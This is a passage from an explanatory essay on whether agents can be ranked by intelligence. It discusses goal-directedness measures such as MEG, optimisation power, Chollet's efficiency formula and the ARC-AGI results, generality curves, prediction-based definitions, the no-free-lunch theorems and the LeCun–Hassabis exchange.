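where p is the probability that the predicting policy gives to the action, and the sum runs over all decisions. For the mouse, the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. This scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is exactly 1 bit.

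When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every goal in a chosen class and take the highest. The maximum possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, so ten left-or-right turns allow up to 10 bits and twenty turns allow up to 20.

MEG was designed to measure goal-directedness, not ability. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it, because it is as predictable as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score. A low score is ambiguous too, since the agent may be unable to achieve the goal or may not be trying to. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses standard capability tests before it looks for goals.

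### Charging for complicated goals

Another proposal from AI alignment research looks for a goal that is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is an objective U and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

C is a measure in bits that combines a program's length with the time and memory it uses. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments. So g is the number of bits needed to succeed beyond those needed to state the goal and the beliefs. C includes time and memory because a very short program could otherwise find the best action by trying everything.

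This deals with contrived goals, such as making exactly the moves that an agent in fact makes. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy itself, so g is near zero. A driver who has memorised one list of ten turns also scores about zero, because a very simple program can do the same. A driver who can reach any address in any town has a goal that is nearly as easy to state, but matching that driver takes a far more complex program.

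Once U and ζ are fixed, g is essentially optimisation power again, applied to policies instead of outcomes and with a baseline that favours programs using few resources. The definition still needs a reference machine, but changing the machine shifts g by at most a constant, whereas the universal score can change almost completely. This is an advantage, although the constant may be larger than the difference between the two agents being compared. Someone also has to decide how heavily to penalise the use of time and memory. To show that an agent has a high g, one would have to prove that no program using fewer resources does as well, which is hard for any interesting task.

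### Measuring what most goals require

One can also score an agent without identifying its final goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and one whose goal is to make staples would both begin by securing energy and materials. Researchers call such aims *convergent instrumental goals* because they help with almost any final goal. On this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these instrumental goals, so making no staples would not count against the paperclip machine.

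One then reverse engineers the agent's final goal by looking for changes to the agent that leave its intelligence the same. Whatever differs is treated as its goal. Suppose an agent starts at a fork, goes left or right, and then stays on that side forever. It gives each place a value and always moves to the most valuable place it can reach. The values of left and right can be anything, but the fork's value must equal the larger of the two for the agent's values to be consistent. The agent's goal is therefore in the values of left and right. In an animal's brain, it is much harder to tell which parts one can change without changing the animal's intelligence.

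This scores every agent on the same list of useful things, so it no longer scores agents by their own goals. Somebody has to choose and weigh the items, and their value depends on the environment.

### An agent that wants very little

A goal can be easy because many outcomes satisfy it. Suppose a second driver knows the town as well as the first but is happy with any of 256 streets by the sea, all reached through the same first two turns. This driver scores 2 bits for reaching one of them, and a driver who is happy anywhere always scores 0. Optimisation power measures what an agent achieved, so a low score may reflect an easy goal rather than a lack of skill.

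Other goals are easy to achieve even though few outcomes satisfy them. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the examples of a person who is perfectly happy watching television at home all day, and an agent with two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. If the baseline treats all outcomes as equally likely, the television viewer scores very high, and pressing the first button scores far more bits than pressing the second, although it is no harder. A better baseline would fix this, but choosing one requires already knowing how easy each outcome is to achieve.

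MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on easy goals. Their agent had to cross a small grid to the top right corner, avoiding a cliff along the top row while wind sometimes blew it upwards. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each size. As the goal became easier, the score for that goal fell, because reaching it was weaker evidence of trying. When they searched over many possible goals, the score stayed high, because the agent following the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal.

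If the seaside driver always ends up on the same street, MEG can give up to 10 bits for wanting that street, although any of the 256 streets would have satisfied the driver. The score is higher only because MEG assumes a goal that the driver does not have.

Under the cost-based definition, pressing a button or sitting on a sofa earns almost no credit, since a trivial program does just as well. An able person with modest wishes can still earn credit, because a policy includes what the person would do in other circumstances. For example, it counts if a television viewer would learn electronics to repair a broken set, provided that such breakdowns are likely enough under ζ. The test based on instrumental goals is harsher on agents that want little. They have no reason to gather energy or influence, so they rank low however well they get what they want.

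### Behaviour that fits several goals

Even sensible explanations of an agent's behavior can disagree about its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The score depends on which goal the agent has. Suppose 32 of the driver's 1,024 destinations, including the airport, have a railway station. Arriving at the airport then scores 10 bits if the driver wanted the airport and 5 if the driver wanted any station.

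Optimisation power can't be used to choose between these goals, because it takes the goal as given. MEG uses the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour, which tends to favour narrow goals. In the extreme case, if the class of goals includes goals about the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They suggest considering only goals about other things, such as the agent's position, but someone has to decide which things to include.

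Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a maze with no cheese in it, where a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering about. Both mice score zero on MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows how well a model fits a system and cannot be an objective measure of the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues claim less for MEG than this criticism suggests, since they describe the score as evidence and accept that a system may have goals that the chosen variables do not reveal. Looking inside the system might help, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a policy's internal workings as well as its behaviour. But Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach still has trouble telling a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it.

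The cost-based definition rules out interpreting the driver as someone who wants to avoid the airport and gets every turn wrong. Under that reversed goal, the driver's policy is the worst possible, so even the lowest-cost policy does at least as well, and the score is zero bits. But this works only because the definition includes the assumption that agents are good at getting what they want, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply. It is also unclear whether a high g determines the goal. The proposal included a conjecture that it does, at least approximately, but the first formal version of the conjecture is probably false. This ambiguity doesn't affect the test based on instrumental goals as long as all the plausible goals require the same intermediate steps.

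### Comparing bits across goals

Two agents with different goals can both earn 10 bits. If they act in the same world and have the same default distribution, each achieved something that had a probability of 1 in 1,024. This comparison is valid whatever the agents wanted, but it is based on how rare their results were, which is a poor guide to ability.

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that finding the highest of many peaks seems to take a more powerful agent than climbing a single hill in an equally large landscape, even though the two results may be equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that the measure was never meant to capture effort, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another. Another reader asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also help people to achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky defines intelligence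 as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes resources into account, and does not equate it with the number of bits an agent scores in a single domain. But an average over domains needs a weight for each domain, the same problem Legg and Hutter faced with environments.

Repetition makes bits even harder to interpret. Bits add up, so a chess program that wins a hundred games scores a hundred times as many bits as it does for one win, although it plays no better. Yudkowsky notes that people instead consider winning all the games no greater an achievement than writing the program. One could count bits per game, but there is no obvious equivalent of a game for an agent that runs a company or raises a child.

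Bits are easiest to interpret when two agents share a goal and a baseline. But in that case, a result with more bits is just one that both agents would prefer, and we could already rank the results by their shared preference ordering. Bits add information only when the goals differ, and then the ranking depends on the baseline.

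## Ranking by learning efficiency and breadth instead of goals reached

The universal score and optimisation power both measure what an agent achieves, regardless of how it gained the ability. An agent that was given a complete list of good moves scores as high as one that worked them out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objects that, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task. That skill is then poor evidence of how the system would cope with a new task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise.

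### Chollet's measure part by part

A system practises a task and then takes a test, and its score is its *skill*. The next three quantities all refer to the solution, meaning the shortest program that reaches the required skill. The solution's length is its Kolmogorov complexity, the measure Legg and Hutter apply to environments.

*Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the system already contains before it practises. Suppose the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down from scratch, but only 900 with access to the unpractised system. The system's prior knowledge is then 0.1.

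*Experience* is the share of the solution that the practice data supplies, added up step by step. Data adds nothing if it is irrelevant or repeats what the system has already learned. But data that repeats something the system failed to learn the first time counts again, so slow learners accumulate more experience on the way to the same skill.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has the unpractised system and the shortest program that performs best on the practice situations. If the test only repeats those situations, as when a player of noughts and crosses has already practised every position, nothing is missing and the difficulty is zero. The task then adds nothing to the system's intelligence, even if the system gets a perfect score.

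Each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Chollet averages this over the possible courses of practice and then over the *scope*, which is the set of tasks under consideration. He weights each task by how much people value skill at it.

Two systems of equal skill can therefore differ in intelligence. Suppose both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first began with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second began with 0.3 and needed 0.5, so its score is 0.5. A buyer has a reason to prefer the first system if they expect the work to change and efficiency on this task carries over to the next, but not if they want only this task done.

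*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That doubt seems right to me for agents that have finished learning. A retired engineer who picks up new skills slowly may still solve problems that a quick student cannot.

The formula removes one kind of dependence on context, since it no longer matters how much practice or built-in knowledge an agent got. The ranking still depends on the scope and its weights, and Chollet accepts that the value of a scope is a matter of judgement. It also depends on the reference machine used to measure program lengths, and this choice again matters most when the programs are short.

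### How the ARC-AGI tests have gone

No program can calculate the shortest solution to every task, so Chollet designed a test that tries to hold prior knowledge and experience constant. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the tasks on a short list of assumptions about the world, as close as possible to those people are born with. If everyone starts with this knowledge and sees the same few examples, differences in skill should mostly reflect differences in intelligence.

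ARC-AGI-1 is the original test, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. It also counts the player's actions, a direct measure of experience.

| Test | People | Best model results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
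| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each task | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 100% with the provider's own software, 81.2% with standard software |

The human results for the first two tests come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, so the table does not show that a typical person would solve them all. Most of the model scores come from *Results*, a leaderboard kept by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

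Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to R&D World. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares that model with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to solve the games, because it thought models would need to explore more.

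These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored at most 62.7 percent. It reached 99.9 percent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when OpenAI changed two settings of this kind. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

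The choice of software can reverse the order of two models. On the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100 percent to 97.7. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that with the standard software, Fable leads by 81.2 percent to 70.3. If a model with different software counts as a different agent, which is a fair description, then nothing has reversed, but the test ranks combinations of model and software and gives no single answer to which model is more intelligent.

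It is also hard to say how much prior knowledge a model brings. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. It learns each game only by testing hypotheses and keeping notes in files, and its weights do not change in response to the test games. But it is built on a language model with 176 billion parameters, and some of its submissions used weights trained further with reinforcement learning before the test. In Chollet's formula, both count as prior knowledge to the extent that they help with the puzzles.

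Faisal mentions a model at the other extreme, with 76 million parameters and no earlier training, that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's system has 2.4 times its skill. Assuming the generalisation difficulty is the same for both, the small model is more intelligent by Chollet's formula if Frieder's system had more than 2.4 times as much prior knowledge and experience. Nobody has measured whether it did. Comparisons with people are even harder, because a person brings the results of evolution and years of daily life. Chollet advises comparing only systems with a shared scope and similar prior knowledge, and a person and a language model hardly have similar prior knowledge.

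Human standards also determine the scope. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it sets the difficulty of its games by testing people. Chollet admits that human generality is limited, so this tests human-like intelligence rather than intelligence in general. For each new version, ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and models cannot yet do, which it calls the residual gap. That is a sensible way to find out what models lack, but a model's score on the newest version will tend to understate how it compares with people on tasks chosen without regard to who is good at them. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

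Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games from less interaction than people need. ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

### Capability and generality

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that on Chollet's definition, a more intelligent agent is also more general, since it can apply its intelligence to a broader range of skills. This doesn't follow from the formula. An agent that earns 3 on one task and 0 on two others averages 1, while one that earns 0.8 on all three averages 0.8. The narrower agent ranks higher, so breadth has to be measured separately.

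In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality, which Dhar and colleagues restate. To apply it, a researcher sorts tasks by difficulty and plots an agent's average success at each level. The height of the curve shows the agent's capability, and the shape shows its generality. A general agent in this sense succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails at nearly everything beyond it.

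Agents D and E in the table below have equal averages but very different curves. Tasks are spread evenly along a difficulty scale from 0 to 4.

| Agent | Easiest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Hardest quarter | Average | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |

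D's curve is flat at 1 and then drops straight to 0, so anyone who knows a task's difficulty can predict whether D will solve it. E's curve is a horizontal line, so knowing a task's difficulty doesn't help predict whether E will solve it. E might be a specialist that solves every task about numbers and none about words.

The last column uses the formula that Dhar and colleagues give:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, generality = 1/S.

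Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the agent's average success at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. The *spread*, S, is smaller when the agent's successes are closer together on the difficulty scale, and a smaller spread is supposed to mean a more general agent. By this measure, D is twice as general as E, as intended.

But F and G show that the formula has serious problems. F fails at everything easy and succeeds at everything hard, yet it gets the same score as D, because the score depends only on how closely successes bunch and not on where they fall. Dhar and colleagues introduced the measure partly to distinguish agents that fail on trivial tasks from agents that fail on the hardest ones, but it doesn't distinguish F from D. G solves everything and comes last, because its successes cover the whole difficulty scale. The curves are more informative than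 the score, since they show that D is reliable up to medium difficulty, that G is reliable throughout, and that neither is true of E or F.

The curves remove some dependence on context. If a test includes more hard tasks, an agent's average falls, but its curve doesn't change. But the curves still depend on the mix of tasks within each level. E's success rate at every level would rise if more of the tasks were about numbers.

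Someone also has to decide which tasks are difficult. Dhar and colleagues require only that difficulty increase with the resources needed to solve a task, but these differ between solvers. A calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers almost instantly, a task that takes most people several minutes, but it can't recognise a friend, which most people do instantly. On a scale based on human effort, a calculator looks like F.

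Changing the order of difficulty can also reverse a ranking. Agent A from the opening table has success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on tasks 1, 2 and 3, and B has a rate of 0.6 on each. Suppose each task takes up an equal stretch of a difficulty scale from 0 to 3. If the order from easy to hard is 1, 2, 3, the formula gives A a higher generality score than B, 1.04 against 0.86. If task 3 is easier than task 2, B scores higher, with 0.86 against 0.84.

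### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to assess only how broadly and reliably a model performs, not how intelligent it is. They separate three assumptions behind talk of intelligent models: that a good system should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They argue that only the first is needed.

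Part of their case is that the models that did best on ARC were not always the ones people preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from different models. ARC results also did not carry over consistently to tasks such as answering questions or extracting names from text. This is evidence against using ARC scores to predict usefulness. It is weaker evidence against intelligence being a real property, because people may prefer an answer for its tone, and a test can measure a real property poorly.

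They also imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for good average performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second tests only handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that the sports make incompatible demands. The story illustrates the distinction well but proves little, because the outcomes are stipulated. If the sports' demands conflict enough to make the third robot fail, the first engineer would presumably have trouble too.

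The more formal argument is that if evaluators draw tasks independently from a distribution, averaging over n tasks estimates a model's overall performance about √n times more accurately than testing on one. With 100 tasks, the error is about a tenth as large. This is a good reason to test on many tasks, but the argument assumes the distribution has already been chosen.

Dhar and colleagues write that evaluators need only specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing, not a permanent core. This lets a company change the sample when its work changes. But a sample is representative only of some larger set of tasks, and choosing that set is the same problem as choosing weights for A and B. I think the main advantage of the new vocabulary is that it makes this choice easier to notice. Someone who hears that a model is general is more likely to ask "over which tasks?"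 than someone who hears that it is intelligent.

### Intelligence as prediction

Chen keeps the word intelligence and looks for a definition that applies equally to people and machines. Chen considers six candidates: IQ, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. Chen judges them by Carnap's four criteria for a good replacement concept, which are similarity to the everyday idea, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. To be exact, a definition must mean the same thing for people and machines. For example, Chen thinks a definition based on making good use of memory would be unclear, because one can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

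Chen finds prediction the most promising, with high explanatory power and good prospects for testing. Prediction also seems not to depend on goals. A forecast of rain is right or wrong whatever the forecaster wants, and two agents with opposite goals can be compared by their forecasts of the same events. In this respect, prediction depends less on goals than Chollet's measure, which needs a standard of success for every task.

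Someone still has to choose what the agents should predict. One may be better at forecasting the weather and another at forecasting how a conversation will go. Even for the same events, the ranking can depend on how errors are scored. Suppose an event happens nine times out of ten. One forecaster always gives it a probability of 99 percent, and another always says 80 percent. If the score is the squared difference between forecast and result, their average errors are 0.098 and 0.100, so the first forecaster is slightly better. Another common rule uses the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The average penalties are then 0.47 and 0.36, so the second forecaster is clearly better, because this rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Which rule is appropriate depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do.

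Chen raises a different objection, that predictive ability alone does not explain how predictions lead to action and benefit. An agent could foresee everything and do nothing about it. Chen's *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions, which Chen calls gainability. This is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, but it makes intelligence depend on goals again. Suppose a farmer and an office worker forecast rain equally well, but only the farmer can use the forecast, to save a harvest. It would be odd to call the farmer more intelligent for that reason. A fair comparison of their ability to benefit would require giving them the same opportunities and deciding what counts as a benefit.

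## The view that no ranking exists without a chosen set of problems

Every measure so far has needed a choice that the agents' own properties do not determine. Legg and Hutter's measure needs a reference machine, optimisation power needs a baseline, Chollet's formula needs a scope, and Chen's measure needs a list of events to predict. Sceptics about a general ranking think that no measure can avoid such a choice, because "more intelligent" is an incomplete phrase, like "nearer". Nobody can say whether Lyon or Geneva is nearer without knowing nearer to what. Given Paris, the answer is a fact about distances. Likewise, given a task distribution, anyone can check which of two agents does better on it.

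In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) similarly argues that calling a system intelligent is a judgement about how it handles particular situations, not a description of a capacity it has in every situation. Klotz adds that people judge success by standards that suit people, such as technology and control over their surroundings. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the crabs do far better if the standard is how long a lineage survives. Hardly anyone means survival when they talk about intelligence, so this comparison does not upset any ranking of intelligence, but it does illustrate that a standard can favour whoever picked it.

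The sceptics' best and more general argument is that any difference in how two agents behave will help in some surroundings and hurt in others, as "always guess two" does with bent coins and with fair ones. The *no-free-lunch theorems* formalise this idea.

### Two bowls of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds, none of them tasty, and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. The table shows how many of the two predictions are right in each case.

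| Truth about the two bowls | Predict no, no | Predict no, yes | Predict yes, no | Predict yes, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No, yes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If the four answers are equally likely, every learner averages one right out of two, the same as tossing a coin. A learner that predicts two more bad bowls after six does no better than one that treats a good bowl as overdue. The first six bowls don't help, because under this assumption each untried bowl has an even chance of being tasty, whatever the others were like.

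The tie disappears when the first answer has a weight of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each. The learner that predicts no change then averages 1.6, and the one that predicts a change averages 0.4.

Unequal weights do not always make one prediction better than another. Suppose the two bowls are certain to be alike, and equally likely to be good or bad. Every prediction again gets one bowl right on average. But a learner that expected the bowls to match, and could taste the seventh before predicting the eighth, would always get the eighth right.

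Feedback on earlier predictions doesn't help when all histories are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts on three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, and finds out before making the next prediction. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one.

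### The theorems and their conditions

David Wolpert proved the general result for learning in the 1990s. A learner sees some labelled examples and predicts the labels of other cases. If every possible relation between cases and labels has equal weight, any two learners A and B have the same expected error:

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B),

where d is the training data and Φ is the error on cases outside it.

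Only new cases count, because otherwise a learner that remembered the six bowls would beat one that forgot them. The result also depends on how mistakes are scored. If missing a disease counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who always diagnoses the disease does better on average than one who never does, even if every pattern of illness is equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter mention an objection of this kind in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011).

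Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search, which means looking for the highest or lowest value of a function by trying one point after another. A company that tests mixtures of chemicals to find the most effective drug has a search problem. The theorem requires a finite number of points and values, and it ignores repeated tries at the same point. The score can depend in any way on the values found, but not on anything else, such as the time on the clock. Under these conditions,

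Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B),

where the sum runs over every possible function f, m is the number of points tried, and Φ is now the score.

When all functions have equal weight, hill climbing, which moves to the highest neighbouring point, is no better at finding a summit than an algorithm that always moves to the lowest. This weighting amounts to giving every point on the map its own random height. The height of one point then doesn't help predict the height of the next, so a climber has no slope to follow.

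Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the no-free-lunch theorem to functions with unequal weights. All search algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if shuffling a function's values among its points never changes the function's weight. Under this condition, a relief map of the Alps would have to be exactly as likely as a map with the same heights scattered at random. Benchmarks need not meet this condition, and Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, examines when equal averages stop matching benchmark results.

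Agent C from the opening table does worse than A on all three tasks, by 0.6 in total. But if both are learners of the kind Wolpert considers, and the three tasks belong to the set of all possible tasks, C must beat A by a total of 0.6 on the remaining tasks, so their overall scores are equal when every task has the same weight.

### Weights for the actual world

One reply is that the actual world is not an equal mixture of all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that equal weights describe a universe in which learning is impossible. However many examples a learner has seen there, each new case remains a fifty-fifty guess, so all learners are equally good.

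Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that equal weights are only a tool in the theorems, not a recommendation. Wolpert puts more emphasis on a simpler formula. For an average score, it is the weighted average from the opening table, with each problem weighted by the probability of facing it. The scores depend on the algorithm and the probabilities depend on the world, so an algorithm does well to the extent that it scores highly on the problems it is likely to face. Wolpert adds that unequal weights alone are no reason to recommend an algorithm, because they might favour its rival. Averaged over all possible sets of weights, the algorithms tie again.

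In 1996, Wolpert took this second average as a sign that equal weights are the typical case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average treats every set of weights as equally likely, so the original objection applies to it too. They think Wolpert needed to justify equal weights, and that others did not need to justify different ones. They also see little reason to believe that learning problems are drawn from an objective distribution in the universe. If they are right about that, people have to choose the task distribution that the sceptics say is missing.

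Wolpert's example of two scientists is a good test of how much the theorems prove. Both have the same learning methods and data. The first holds back part of the data, checks which method predicts it best, and uses that one. Nearly everyone who builds learning systems relies on something like this procedure, called *cross-validation*. The second scientist runs the same check but picks the method that did worst. By the theorem, the two do equally well on average if all possible worlds count equally. Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce an actual case in which the second wins. He also admits that nobody disputes the assumption behind cross-validation, though nobody has stated it exactly.

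So the theorems rule out proving from logic alone that the first scientist has the better method, but they don't make the two scientists equally sensible to hire. Almost everyone thinks past success is some guide to future success, and anyone who thinks so will rank the first scientist higher. But that assumption doesn't settle how to rank agents A and B, which could both rely on past patterns and differ only in which patterns they pick up. For close comparisons like this, the sceptics are right that somebody has to specify the tasks.

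Some learners can be compared without weighting the problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker theorem that, in most standard settings, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This rules out a learner that is best everywhere, but still allows one learner to be better than another. They also report Gordon Belot's results on predicting endless sequences, which show that for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no method is best.

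Two search algorithms with equal averages can also differ in a way that matters to a cautious person. Wolpert points out that one may beat the other on some problem by more than the other ever beats it. Suppose A beats B by 3 on one problem and loses to B by 1 on three others. Their averages are the same, but A's largest shortfall is 1 and B's is 3, so someone following Savage's minimax regret rule would choose A. Wolpert speculates that such differences might eventually justify cross-validation.

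Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer another way to rank methods without relying on one fixed set of problems. They note that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth testing. One can then judge a method by whether it does as well as possible with whatever model the user gives it, and prove that some methods do better than others by this standard. This is rather like Legg and Hutter's agent that can pursue any goal once it receives the rewards. The ranking still depends on users supplying suitable assumptions for each problem.

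### How much simplicity weights help

Hutter and colleagues have tried replacing equal weights with the simplicity weights of universal intelligence. Lattimore and Hutter show that this creates a free lunch in classification: some learners do better than others on average. The gain in search is smaller. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that algorithms perform differently once there are enough points to search. It also proves that, for every algorithm, the expected number of tries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points.

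A problem that is simple to describe can still be hard to solve. Imagine a million boxes, one of which contains a prize. About 20 bits are enough to say which box it is, so a weighting that favors simple descriptions gives this problem far more weight than a random arrangement of a million full and empty boxes. But opening an empty box gives no hint about which remaining box holds the prize. If all positions are equally likely, every search that doesn't reopen boxes takes about half a million tries on average.

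Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into their negative result. Their theorem guarantees only that an algorithm must try some share of the points, which may be tiny (around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for an algorithm with a 100-bit description), so algorithms could still differ greatly. Wolpert does not consider free lunches of this kind a refutation, because they come from assuming a particular set of weights. That seems correct, since someone who accepts simplicity weights has chosen a task distribution and can also choose among reference machines.

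### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about this question. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. LeCun had made a similar argument in an earlier talk, described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, where he said that people cannot notice problems they cannot imagine.

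Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. But he argued that a general system with enough time, memory and data could in theory learn anything computable. In this respect, he considers brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines (a Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program). He also found it amazing that people could invent chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

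Hassabis's distinction is reasonable, but we cannot use generality in this sense to rank agents. A very simple program that tries every possible program in turn could also learn a great deal with unlimited time and memory. It differs from a person in how much it can learn with the time and data actually available, and that varies from problem to problem. Hassabis concedes this about finite systems, so the two disagree less about ranking than their tone suggests.

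A comment on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* describes a more reasonable position close to LeCun's, that the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is misleading and "human-level AI" would be better. That would be an objection only to the wording. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which many would call AGI.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

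A few months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that people then mistook these skills for generality. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better.

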